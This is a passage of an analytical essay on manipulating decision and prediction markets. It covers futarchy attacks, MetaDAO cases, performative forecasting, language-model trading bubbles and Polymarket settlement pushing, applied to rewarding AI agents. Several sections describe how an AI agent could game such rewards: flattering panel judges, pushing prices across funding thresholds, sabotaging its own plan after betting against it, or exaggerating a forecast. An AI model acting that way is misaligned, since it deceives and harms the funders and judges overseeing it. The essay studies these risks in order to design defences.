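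A commenter in the forum thread thought this was more of a theoretical problem than a practical one. If a proposer can take 2% once, others will expect it to happen again, so the token's value to holders should fall by much more than 2% if the proposal passes. The commenter compared this to David Friedman's argument that whoever pays a small tribute once has no natural point at which to refuse the next demand. When somebody asked the Kleros cooperative for a job at an inflated salary, the commenter would have valued its token 5–10% lower if the cooperative agreed, although the salary itself might have cost 1 or 2%.

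A discount of that size could make the attack unprofitable. If holders valued the token at $0.90 after approval, the proposer would overpay by $0.12 per token and lose $1.2m on 10 million tokens to gain $1m. At $0.95, the attack would still make $300,000.

The post's author answered that approving one bad proposal doesn't make the next one pass, because the same 2% rule applies each time. The commenter partly agreed, but said that approval would still be evidence that the organisation was already easy to exploit. In this case, decision selection bias protects the holders. The author accepted this, but added that the protection works only if the weakness lasts, and that any reform that removes the bias also removes the protection. Also, a 10% discount won't make a holder sell if they think the token is worth 15% more than its price.

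#### Working only if others object

Here a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a digital wallet company. The work would cost the proposer $180,000 and is worth it to the organisation. The proposer holds the pass price at $1.02, but a token would be worth $0.99 if the work never happened.

The proposer makes more by skipping the work if other traders sell fewer than 6 million tokens, and by doing it if they sell more. If they sell 4 million, the proposer skips the work and overpays for the tokens by $120,000, which is less than the work would cost, and keeps $180,000. If they sell 10 million, skipping the work would mean overpaying by $300,000, so the proposer does the work, which makes the tokens worth what it paid, and keeps $120,000.

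An agent that earns its full reward when its proposal passes has no further reason to do what it proposed. A contract requiring the work would solve this problem, but the proposer can write terms that leave delivery optional. With an AI agent, the designer could instead withhold the reward until someone has checked the finished work.

#### Waiting for news

A proposer can also create the conditions of Dynomight's second coin market on purpose. Suppose a $600,000 marketing campaign is worth $1.2m if a large exchange joins in, and $100,000 if it doesn't. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the expected result is

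$$0.2(\$1.2\text{m})+0.8(\$0.1\text{m})-\$0.6\text{m}=-\$280{,}000$$

If the proposal comes up before the exchange has decided, traders know it will pass mostly when the exchange joins, and price it accordingly. In the post's figures, the pass price would be $0.9907 if approval were certain, but $1.02 if the proposal were approved only when the exchange joins. The proposer doesn't have to buy anything.

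The example is fragile because $1.02 only just clears the margin, and any chance of passing without the exchange would bring the fair price below it. A bigger prize would make it less fragile. If the exchange's involvement made the campaign worth $1.8m, the expected result would still be a loss of $160,000, but the fair pass price would stay above $1.02 even if a third of approvals came without the exchange. As long as prices are accurate, the organisation gains on average from the approvals, but it loses on those that come before the news, which a better rule would have rejected.

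The post proposes separating decisions from payments. In most cases, chosen at random, the organisation follows the market's advice and refunds all trades. In the rest, the trades stand and the organisation decides at random. But this makes the $1m attack far cheaper. If 90% of markets end in refunds and a coin toss decides the others, the proposer pays for the push only 5% of the time and gets the money 95% of the time. Other traders would then have to sell 475 million tokens, instead of 25 million, to make the attack unprofitable. The bronze bull's critic raises the same objection to random settlement. Paying more on the few trades that stand would fix this, as in the randomised decision markets described earlier, but the possible payouts would be much larger.

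#### Deliberate vagueness

A proposer asks for $750,000 for a package of trading services and says that the partner and terms must stay confidential until approval. The package is really worth $150,000. A sceptic could sell a million tokens at $1.02 and make $26,000 if the package is as bad as it looks. But some proposers with good projects also hide the details, so that they can buy tokens cheaply first. If this is one of those, a token will be worth $1.08 and the sceptic loses $60,000. A sceptic who sees a 40% chance of this expects

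$$0.6(\$26{,}000)-0.4(\$60{,}000)=-\$8{,}400$$

and doesn't sell, despite thinking the proposal is probably bad. Any chance above about 30% is enough to keep the sceptic out.

If an AI agent is the only trader that can tell whether a technical plan will work, other traders are in the sceptic's position even when the agent has published every detail.

#### Threats

A firm that provides trading services asks an organisation to pay $500,000 for a renewal worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if the organisation refuses. The overpayment lowers the pass price to $0.99, but the threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965. The proposal now needs a pass price of only $0.9843, so it succeeds even though both prices are accurate. The organisation would do better with a reputation for refusing threats, but it can't build one if it decides by comparing the two prices.

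The commenter's argument about future extraction is stronger here. If holders discounted the token by another 1% on approval, the pass price would fall to about $0.98, which would block the renewal. The author points out that a more damaging threat could still outweigh the discount, and that the system rewards people for finding new ways to hurt the organisation. Training an agent on approvals would reward it for the same thing if it ever tried a threat that worked.

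### MetaDAO's markets

The most widely cited attempt to buy a decision is an early proposal on MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain. Ben Hawkins asked to buy 1,500 of its META tokens for $50,000, or $33.33 each, when the market price was $55–60. The total discount was worth $32,500–$40,000. The proposal would pass if the average pass price was more than 5% above the average fail price.

According to a draft FAQ from MetaDAO, Hawkins put around $250,000 into getting the proposal passed, but "the market ultimately rebuffed him". In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, one of the founders explains that Hawkins bid about twice the going price in the pass market, and others sold to him because they expected to buy back at a lower price if the proposal passed. The founder estimated trading volume at roughly $100,000 to $500,000 per proposal, so the amount Hawkins put in was comparable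 to the usual volume of an entire market.

The proposal failed, which under MetaDAO's rules reversed all trades in the pass market. Hawkins should therefore have got the $250,000 back, although people often describe it as spent. The traders who stopped him earned nothing for it, because their sales were reversed too.

Hawkins would have lost much more money by succeeding than by failing. Spending all $250,000 on tokens at double their value would have meant overpaying by about $125,000 to gain at most $40,000. A founder quoted in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* links the attempt to the common suspicion that futarchy is just voting by rich people, which suggests the attempt was at least partly a test. Someone trying to make money would have held the price just over 5% above the fail price, which would have attracted fewer sellers than Hawkins did by bidding double the tokens' value.

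Hawkins's second attempt, to buy 500 META, also failed, and the investment firm Pantera Capital failed with an offer to buy $50,000 worth. Helius takes these failures as evidence that MetaDAO is hard to manipulate. But MetaDAO says that anyone with enough capital can pass or fail any proposal, though passing an unpopular one takes more.

#### The $6m sale

In October 2025 MetaDAO's market rejected a much larger sale. Two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant, would have paid $6m for about 1.47 million new tokens at $4.08 each, 30–40% below the market price, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. Traders exchanged about $879,000 in the decision markets. META rose more than 16% to $6.95 when the vote ended, though other good news contributed.

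The rise implies a price of about $6 beforehand. At that price the buyers would have gained about $2.8m, and each existing token would have lost roughly 2% of its value. That loss is about as small as the one in the $1m example, where holders supposedly won't sell enough to stop a determined proposer. Here traders did reject the proposal, but The Defiant doesn't report that either firm tried to push the price, so the vote shows only that traders can recognise a bad discount when nobody is pushing the price in its favour.

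Variant later invested anyway. Barabander and Longarzo, in *Investing in MetaDAO*, announced the deal with the phrase "second time's a charm".

#### What these cases can show

MetaDAO's markets use real money, so the Hawkins attempt is better evidence than an invented example. It shows that a large, open attempt to buy a decision can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts fail. Even if Hawkins' two proposals and Pantera's offer all counted as attempts, three failures in a row would happen one time in eight if half of all attempts succeeded.

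The best-known cases are the easiest for other traders to price. Anyone can compare $33.33 with $55 and see who gains. A vague proposal, or one whose author may not do the work, is much harder to price. A successful attack might never be recognised, because to outsiders it looks like a popular proposal that passed. Finding one would require checking who bought in each approved proposal's pass market and whether the work was ever done. MetaDAO also sells its system to other organisations, so it has a reason to talk about the attempts that failed.

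### Human gatekeepers

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that, for now, markets alone can't stop all five attacks. Reviewers would have to reject vague proposals, optional delivery and threats before trading starts, and sometimes punish the proposer. The author knows of no other defence that covers all five. But reviewers can approve their own bad proposals and block other people's, so holders have to trust them instead of the market.

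An entry fee is a weaker filter, but it doesn't require anyone to judge proposals. In the discussion of *Votes as buy orders*, a related voting scheme, a participant points out that nobody has a reason to tie up money opposing a proposal that seems certain to fail, so some of these will pass. One suggestion in that discussion is to charge proposers 1% of the funds they request. The fee for the $1m transfer would be $10,000, and a proposer who stands to gain $600,000 would pay it if the chance of success were above about 1.7%. The fee would discourage a flood of hopeless proposals but not a serious attack.

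MetaDAO's markets already depend on human judgement in places. Blockworks describes MetaDAO's company as "algorithmically managed", with all decisions going through the markets. But in 2026 a proposal to buy out the holders of another token, ZKFG, passed its market and was never carried out. Solana Compass' *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks* lists missing escrow documents, unclear terms for transferring intellectual property, and instructions that the blockchain couldn't execute. The next version led to private negotiations between MetaDAO and Zinc, the business involved. A third version passed on 20 June with a pass price of $0.1614 and a fail price of $0.1545, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take-private as ZKFG-008 passes*.

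After the $6m sale failed, DBA's co-founder suggested that in future MetaDAO's team could set price limits and settle the final terms privately with the buyer. A co-founder of MetaDAO also favoured giving negotiators more authority. That would avoid publishing a fixed discount for everyone to trade against, but it would give negotiators some of the power that futarchy was supposed to take from them.

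Reviewers who watch the prices can make mistakes, as the suspicious managers did in the experiment by Choo and colleagues. Checking proposals before trading opens avoids this problem because there are no prices yet to be suspicious of.

An AI agent's designer concedes less by relying on a gatekeeper than an organisation that wants nobody in charge does, because the designer already controls the agent's training. The designer can keep the agent out of the pass market, reject threats, and reward only finished work. Some checks are quick, such as whether a proposal names its partners and sets a deadline. It is much harder to check whether the agent has timed a proposal around news that only it expects.

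## Prices that bring about what they predict

Suppose a funder backs the agent's plan only if the plan's price reaches 0.50. The panel has a 0.8 chance of approving the plan with the money and a 0.2 chance without it, and no trades are refunded. If the price is 0.20, the funder declines and the chance of approval is 0.2. If the price is 0.80, the funder pays and the chance of approval is 0.8, so both prices are accurate.

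Let *f(p)* be the true probability once people have reacted to a price of *p*. A price is accurate if

$$p = f(p)$$

and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The funding example has two, 0.20 and 0.80. The higher one is a self-fulfilling price, since it is accurate only because the funder acted on it.

### Making money by pushing the price

In the earlier examples, a trader who pushed a correct price expected to lose money. With a funder watching, the same trader can expect a profit. On a logarithmic market maker with *b* = $100, starting at 0.20:

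| Push | Cost | Contracts bought | Average payout if the funder pays | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.50 | $47.00 | 139 | $110.90 | $63.90 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | $138.63 | 277 | $221.81 | $83.18 |

Once the funder has paid, 0.80 is the right price, so counter-traders have nothing to correct. If the price were still 0.50, it would be too low and they would buy. An agent could therefore gain from this push even if it were rewarded only for trading profit, a reward that discouraged manipulation when the price had no effect on the plan.

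A rival can still stop the agent by pushing the price below 0.50 before the funder reads it. The agent's 139 contracts are then worth about $28, and it loses $19. The agent profits on average if the price has more than a 23% chance of holding. The rival can profit too, because pushing the price from 0.80 to just under 0.50 also costs $47 and returns $111 on average. The last trader to move the price across the threshold wins at the other's expense, so a fast trader with a large budget can beat one who knows more about the plan.

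The push may do some good, since the plan gets money it can use. But the contract pays on approval, whatever the grant costs the funder. If approval is worth $1m to the funder and the grant costs $700,000, the grant brings an average benefit of only $600,000. The funder then loses $100,000 on average, but the push is just as profitable.

People usually react less sharply than this funder. Suppose the true probability rises by $\alpha$ points for each point added to the price. A small push from $p_0$ to $p_0+d$ costs about $p_0+d/2$ per contract, and each contract is then worth $p_0+\alpha d$, which gives an average profit per contract of

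$$\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)d$$

At an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the reaction halves the loss from a push. Above 0.5, the push makes money if the price stays up until people react. Whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, the price has moved further than the truth, so other traders can profit by pushing it back.

### Short sellers and cancelled projects

Share prices affect real decisions in a similar way. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, estimated how a lower share price changes a company's chance of being taken over. Simply comparing share prices with takeovers understates the effect, because prices also rise when traders expect a takeover. To avoid this problem, they used price changes linked to withdrawals from mutual funds. A fall in valuation from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with an average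 chance of 6%.

*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes how a speculator can profit from this kind of feedback even when he has no private information. A manager watches the company's share price to help decide whether to invest in a project. The speculator sometimes knows whether the project is good. Trading works as in Kyle's model, but takes place in two rounds before the manager decides.

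Say the project is worth $3m or −$2m with equal probability, so the manager would invest if there were no market. The speculator knows which it is nine times in ten. For simplicity, treat one share as a claim on the whole project. In the tenth case, the speculator knows nothing but sells borrowed shares anyway, hoping to buy them back for less. Their model then gives:

| What the orders reveal | Probability | Manager's decision | Speculator's average profit |
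|---|---|---|---|
| Selling pressure in the first round | 2/3 | Cancels | $0 |
| Selling pressure only in the second round | 2/9 | Cancels | $1.07m |
| Nothing, because random purchases hide both sales | 1/9 | Invests | $0.57m |

The speculator's average profit is $0.30m. Some of it comes from selling at a first price of $1.07m. That price is high because the market maker expects informed trading to guide the manager, but the speculator knows that no information is coming and that the project is worth only $0.5m on average. The rest comes from getting the manager to cancel a project that was worth doing.

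Manipulation works best when the project is only slightly worthwhile, its results are very uncertain and the market price usually reflects information the manager lacks. Managers pay more attention to a market with a good record, so such a market is more tempting to manipulate.

Goldstein and Guembel also prove that buying without information is never profitable in their model, although it was in the funding example. Their market maker allows for the effect of orders on the manager's decision, while the logarithmic one just follows its formula. An uninformed buyer in their model also leads the manager to make a bad investment, which lowers the value of the buyer's own shares, whereas the money in the funding example raises the chance of approval.

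One suggested remedy is a moderate charge on short sales, which could drive out uninformed sellers but leave informed ones, who expect to earn more. The company could also commit to investing after mild selling and cancelling only after heavy selling, but it would then go ahead with some bad projects.

### Prices that undo themselves

When people act on a forecast to stop it coming true, there may be no accurate forecast. In Hudson's hospital example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of dying from 90% to 20%. In one version, the hospital sees only one forecast and gives the extra care when it is over 70%. A forecast of 90% leads the hospital to give the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. Ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across 70%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which is still wrong because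 the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%.

A market would have the same problem. While the price is below 0.70, traders expect no extra care and buy, but once it passes 0.70 they expect extra care and sell.

#### Why traders hold back bad news

Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) show that people are discouraged from trading on bad news when managers respond to share prices. If selling shares leads a manager to avoid a bad investment, the company becomes more valuable and the seller earns less or loses money. Buying on good news encourages a good investment, which adds to the buyer's profit. Bad news therefore reaches prices more slowly, and companies invest too much.

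One example is Coca-Cola's attempt to buy Quaker Oats in November 2000. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% on the day the news came out and 2% the next day. The board then rejected the deal, possibly because of the fall, and the shares rose 8% the day after. People who had sold because they thought the deal was bad lost money when the board came to the same view.

The same could happen to a trader who finds a flaw in the agent's plan. Suppose the price is 0.60 and the flaw cuts the true chance of approval to 0.3, but the designer repairs any plan whose price falls below 0.50, which raises its chance to 0.7. With *b* = $100, the trader can buy contracts that pay if the panel rejects the plan:

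| Price after the trade | Designer's response | Cost | Average payout | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Leaves the flaw | $18.23 | $28.38 | $10.15 |
| 0.45 | Repairs the plan | $28.77 | $18.18 | −$10.59 |

The trader stops at 0.50, and the flaw remains. Similarly, Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if a government uses prices to decide when to rescue companies.

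#### When one price has two meanings

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, show that a price can be hard to interpret even if traders know everything about a company and the price reflects all of it. Suppose a board wants to replace the chief executive if the company would otherwise be worth less than $50m, and a replacement adds $10m. If the company is worth $45m under its current chief executive, it trades at $55m because traders expect a replacement. It would also trade at $55m if it were already worth that much and traders expected no replacement, so the board can't tell from the price alone which situation it is in.

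The board needs some information of its own. If its private estimate is always within $4m of the truth, it can tell a company worth $45m from one worth $55m. If the estimate can be off by $6m, an estimate of $50m fits both companies. In general, the board can always make the right choice only if its largest possible error is less than half the value that intervention adds. With errors close to that limit, the model also has equilibria in which the board intervenes too often. With much larger errors, the model has no equilibrium, which the researchers interpret as a breakdown of trade.

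Suggested solutions include publishing the board's own information, watching the prices of several securities, or opening a prediction market on whether the board will intervene. In the example, a high price in that market would indicate that the company is the $45m one.

#### Bonds that convert at a market price

Some banks have issued bonds that turn into shares when the bank is in trouble, and some proposals would use the bank's share price as the trigger. Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang showed that such a bond may leave the bank's shares with more than one equilibrium price, or none. Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and a $20m bond that converts if the share price is $5 or less.

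| New shares if the bond converts | Total value of shares and bond | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Outcomes consistent with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $80m | $6.00 | $4.00 | Both |
| 2 million | $65m | $4.50 | $5.42 | Neither |
| 4 million | $80m | $6.00 | $5.71 | No conversion |

In the first row, bondholders who can push the share price down to $5 swap a $20m bond for shares worth $40m. Issuing 4 million new shares instead would fix this, because at $5 each they are worth $20m, so neither side gains or loses from conversion. But a bank that follows this rule can't use conversion to punish shareholders or managers for taking too much risk.

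### Accuracy rewards when forecasts have effects

The usual argument for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts "performative," a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

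As in decision markets, an accuracy reward favours predictable outcomes, so one accurate forecast can earn a better score than another. Suppose the funded plan has a 0.7 chance of approval instead of 0.8. An accurate forecast of 0.70 then has an expected logarithmic score of −0.61, while an accurate forecast of 0.20 scores −0.50. A single forecaster who wants the best score will forecast 0.20, and the plan will not be funded.

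An accuracy reward can also favour a forecast that isn't accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, so that

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

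The accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. With the logarithmic score, a different forecast does better than all three:

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The AI earns most by exaggerating, and in doing so makes a run almost certain.

The best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate even if only one forecast would be accurate and people react weakly to forecasts. Suppose a forecast of 70% would be accurate, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. Under the quadratic score, another standard proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is 80%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best score to an inaccurate forecast in some situations. In their simulations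 with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the stakes then vary enormously, so the same mistake might cost millions of dollars near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error entirely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs rules that discourage manipulation on yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits.

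#### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers can instead train the forecaster in rounds. In each round, they publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, and train the forecaster to match that frequency. The training treats the observed frequency as fixed, so it doesn't reward the forecaster for influencing it. If the forecasts stop changing between rounds, the final forecast is accurate.

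In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 65% climbs towards 90%, and one that starts at 55% falls towards 10%. The forecaster isn't trying to cause a run, but whether one happens depends on where training began. Forecasts can also keep changing without settling, as in the hospital example.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market ends up close to an accurate price if every trader is small. No trader can then profit much by choosing among the fixed points. This result provides little reassurance in the funding example, where moving the price across the threshold takes only $47.

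### Bubbles among language-model traders

Traders' own expectations can also keep a price too high. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this with language models in a market where forecasts set the price. In each of 50 periods, six models forecast the next period's price of an asset, and the current price was

$$p_t=\frac{\text{average forecast of } p_{t+1}+3}{1.05}$$

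where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. The asset is worth 60, and if all six models forecast 60, the price is 60. Each model earned up to 1,300 points a period for an accurate forecast, and nothing if it was off by more than 7.

This reward barely discourages a shared mistake. If all six models always forecast 100, the price is 98.1, and each model earns about 93% of the maximum reward even though the asset costs 64% more than it is worth.

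The researchers first tested 15 models in markets where all six traders were the same model. Five models produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Prices stayed at or near 60 with three other models, and the remaining seven produced neither result. The more capable models weren't always steadier, since OpenAI's o3 produced a bubble every time and the smaller GPT-4o Mini never did.

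The next experiment put six different models in one market, though only two of them had produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. Gemini 3 Flash, which always forecast 60 when trading with copies of itself, started following the trend when the other five traders were all copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble-prone model. It earned more than they did by predicting what they would forecast, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started following the trend, but more cautiously, and it slowed the bubbles down.

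Gemini had an unfair advantage. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions, probably because it had learned about the original human experiment, published in 2008, during training. The researchers also didn't train any of the models on these rewards. The results are still a warning about rewarding several AI forecasters for closeness to a live price, because they can all score well even when that price is badly wrong.

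In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), a known final payout did not reliably prevent this. Language models traded shares for 20 rounds, after which the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The experimenters had told the models that a share was always worth exactly 14. The average price across all the markets still rose above 14 before falling back.

The models again differed widely. GPT-4o Mini's prices were typically about 10 off the true value, while DeepSeek V3's were almost exactly right. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced one of the worst bubbles, but its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, produced almost none. During bubbles, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to someone else later. Instructions to ride the trend made bubbles larger, and instructions to focus on the share's value made them smaller.

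Ouyang and Sui's prices didn't affect any real decision, and the shares were worth 14 whatever happened. If a funder had been using the prices to decide whether to fund a plan, a bubble that crossed the funding threshold could also have changed the plan's actual chance of success.

### Keeping forecasts from changing outcomes

#### Forecasts nobody acts on

One remedy is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. The designer can hide a random tenth of the forecasts from everyone who might act on them and reward the forecaster only for the hidden ones. The forecaster then has no reason to influence anyone, because its forecasts affect only the cases that don't count towards its reward.

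This suits the hospital, which needs to know each patient's risk of dying without extra care. For the patient in the example, the accurate forecast is 90%. The hospital can give extra care to every patient whose forecast it sees, but it has to leave the other tenth without it. Out of 1,000 patients like this one, 100 would go without extra care, and about 90 of them would die instead of about 20.

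It doesn't suit the funding example. If the funder never pays without seeing a high price, the accurate answer for a hidden forecast is 0.20. The funder then sees a low price in the other nine tenths of cases and rejects a plan that would probably have succeeded.

#### Hiding the price from decision-makers

The funder could also decide without looking at the price. The market would then have only one accurate price, and crossing 0.50 would have no special effect. This works if the designer wants the price only as a reward for the agent, but it is hard to do on a public market, where anyone can look up the price.

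Hiding the price also means giving up whatever traders know about the plan. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the market improves the manager's decisions on average despite the manipulation, since otherwise the manager would ignore the price. Hiding the price in that model would therefore make the manager's decisions worse on average.

#### Conditional questions

The funder can instead ask how likely approval is with the money and how likely it is without. The answers are 0.8 and 0.2 whatever the prices are, so neither forecast can become true because of its price. The funder also learns how much the money would raise the chance of approval, which a single price doesn't show.

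But refunding bets on the option not taken brings back the problems of decision markets, including two that affect prices. Traders lose nothing by betting against an option that is then rejected, and an option's price partly reflects why somebody chose it. Joint scoring doesn't solve these problems for an agent that also wants the grant.

Conditional questions also fail if the forecast affects the outcome in any way other than through the decision they ask about. For example, a high price might attract better staff to the plan even if the funder declines. They also don't suit the bank run, because thousands of depositors each decide whether to withdraw, so there is no single decision to ask about.

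## Changing the event or the human verdict that settles the market

In the funding example, the agent improved its plan's prospects by moving the price first. It can also influence the panel's decision first and let the price follow. Suppose the plan has a 0.60 chance of approval, and the agent raises this to 0.80 by flattering some of the judges, without improving the plan. Any trader who notices should buy until the price reaches 0.80. The price might not reflect the change in a slow market, but in a perfectly efficient one it would, and the agent would receive the full reward.

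With *w* = $50 and a logarithmic market maker with *b* = $100, and ignoring what it costs to sway the judges, the agent can expect:

| What the agent does | Extra reward | Average trading profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys up to 0.80 and leaves the judges alone | $10.00 | −$10.46 | −$0.46 |
| Sways the judges and lets others trade | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Sways the judges and buys up to 0.80 itself | $10.00 | $9.15 | $19.15 |

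Counter-traders don't help here, because 0.80 is the right price and they lose money by selling. More liquidity makes the problem worse because it raises the agent's trading profit. When *b* is about $1,190, an agent that only trades can push the price by just one point, but an agent that has swayed the judges makes about $109 from its trades in the same market.

If the agent sways the judges secretly and can't trade, the price doesn't move until traders find out, so the agent has a reason to let them.

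### The entropy-market problem

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, worries about people who bet on unlikely events and then cause them. A dollar bet on an event at a price of *p* returns 1/*p* dollars if the event happens, so at a price of 0.02 it returns $50. Someone who bets a dollar against the same event and then prevents it gets back only about $1.02. Demski calls this the entropy-market problem because unpredictable destruction is usually easier than unpredictable creation, and bets on it pay well.

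The figure of 1/*p* holds only for the first few contracts, since buying raises the price. With a logarithmic market maker, someone who can make the event certain earns at most $b\ln(1/p)$. For *b* = $100 and a price of 0.02, that maximum is $391, compared with about $2 for someone who can prevent the event.

In the panel case, with the price at 0.60, an agent that can guarantee approval makes 67 cents of profit on the first dollar it bets, while one that can guarantee rejection makes $1.50. Ruining a plan is also easier than winning a panel's approval. Rewarding trading profit discouraged simple price pushing, but here it can teach an agent to bet against its own plan and sabotage it.

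#### Two repairs

Demski's first repair makes anyone who bets on an unlikely event add a deposit of $1-2p$ per contract, which comes back whatever happens. At 0.02, a contract then ties up 98 cents. The second repair adds a loan of the same size for whoever bets on the likely side. For an event priced at 0.02, the returns are:

| Rule | Cash needed to bet on the event | Return from causing it | Cash needed to bet against it | Return from preventing it |
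|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | $0.02 | 4,900% | $0.98 | 2% |
| Deposit | $0.98 | 100% | $0.98 | 2% |
| Deposit and loan | $0.98 | 100% | $0.02 | 100% |

With the deposit, a trader earns the same return for each percentage point of probability added or removed. But the trader can add 98 points and remove only 2, so causing the event still pays far more than preventing it. The deposit also carries no risk, so an outside lender would advance it for a small fee, which would restore most of the original return.

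With the loan, causing the event and preventing it bring the same return at every price. The loan also makes lenders more cautious, because the deposit now backs the other side's loan. If the event happens, the person who bet against it owes 96 cents. If that person doesn't pay, the person who bet on it gets $1 for their 98 cents, even if they forecast the event honestly and did nothing to cause it.

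Both repairs also reduce the return for correctly predicting a rare event, and Demski acknowledges that neither removes the incentive to manipulate. For an AI agent, the more serious weakness is that the repairs change only how much cash the trader ties up. Under all three rules, causing the event earns 98 cents per contract and preventing it earns 2 cents, so the repairs don't change the incentives of an agent that has plenty of cash and a reward based on dollars of profit.

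#### Payments that don't reward sabotage

Traders on the other side might undo the sabotage. In one theoretical model of a company's market on its own project, optimists bet on success and help the project, while pessimists bet against it and hinder it. Their efforts usually cancel out only in part, wasting effort on both sides but still changing the project's chances of success.

The designer could instead use a payment rule that makes sabotage unprofitable. Under the rule described earlier that pays more for good outcomes, an honest forecaster expects $q^2$, so lowering the true chance *q* lowers their own pay. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, found that with *n* participants, any method with this property can cost about *n* times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case. This is roughly because a market pays each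 trader only for the change in score, so the total is about one full score however many people trade, whereas here the designer must pay every forecaster a full score. The rule also pays more for approval however the agent obtains it, so it does not discourage flattery.

### Judges who trade

A judge who owns contracts has a reason to vote for the outcome that pays them more, even if nobody else tries to sway them. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a private opinion and vote yes or no. A contract pays the average vote, so it is worth $1 if both vote yes and 50 cents if they split. The price starts at 50 cents. Alice trades first, Bob may trade next, and then both vote.

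If Alice raises the price, she votes yes whatever she privately thinks. If Bob trades, his vote depends only on the price she leaves him. He can vote yes and push the price to 1, or vote no and push it back to 0.50. With the logarithmic rule and *b* = $100:

| Price Alice sets | Bob's profit if he votes yes | Bob's profit if he votes no | Alice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $35.67 | $8.72 | $33.65 |
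| 0.80 | $22.31 | $22.31 | $47.00 |
| 0.90 | $10.54 | $51.08 | −$51.08 |

Alice therefore stops at 0.80, the highest price at which Bob will still go along with her. Together they take $69.31, the most the market maker can lose. Neither vote has to reflect an honest opinion, and the price shows only which way Alice leaned.

The price is informative only when Bob is unlikely to trade. The model assumes that Bob votes honestly if he doesn't trade, so Alice has to predict his opinion, and other people can work out her own opinion from the price she sets. Under the quadratic score, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob privately favours yes, her price is informative only if his chance of trading is below about 5%. Even then, she votes the way she bet.

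This is close to a worst case, as Chakraborty and Das intended, because each of the two voters controls half the outcome. A judge on a large panel would gain less by voting to match a bet. For a panel of three or five, the result is a good reason to bar every judge from trading in the market.

### Pushing the number that settles a contract

The five-minute bitcoin contracts on Polymarket are the best-documented case of traders changing an outcome they have bet on. Dai, Jia and Yu measured who gained and lost between February and April 2026. They flagged 1,613 five-minute windows, a tenth of the total, in which orders for bitcoin during the last ten seconds were unusually one-sided. They labelled 821 wallets as likely manipulators because each had traded in at least five of these windows and made at least $2,000 in them.

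| Type of trader | Profit in flagged windows | Profit in all other windows |
|---|---|---|
| Likely manipulators | $8.22m | $0.09m |
| Market makers | −$0.62m | $3.11m |
| Everyone else | −$7.61m | −$3.20m |

Some of the pattern in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the wallets. Among 243,000 wallets, some will pass a test of past profit by luck, and lucky wallets would also break even elsewhere. The results of the bets are stronger evidence, because the researchers flagged windows without looking at who won. In flagged windows where the contract was near even odds and the late orders went against the slight favourite, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal windows.

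A small betting market moved the much larger bitcoin market. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and about $3.15m of bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The flagged windows fell more often at weekends and overnight, when an order of the same size moves bitcoin's price further.

The contract settled on a figure that combined prices from many exchanges, rather than on Binance's price. This protects against manipulation less than it appears to. Traders quickly close any gap between exchanges, so a push on the largest one soon moves prices on the others. A panel of five judges has the same weakness if four of them defer to the fifth.

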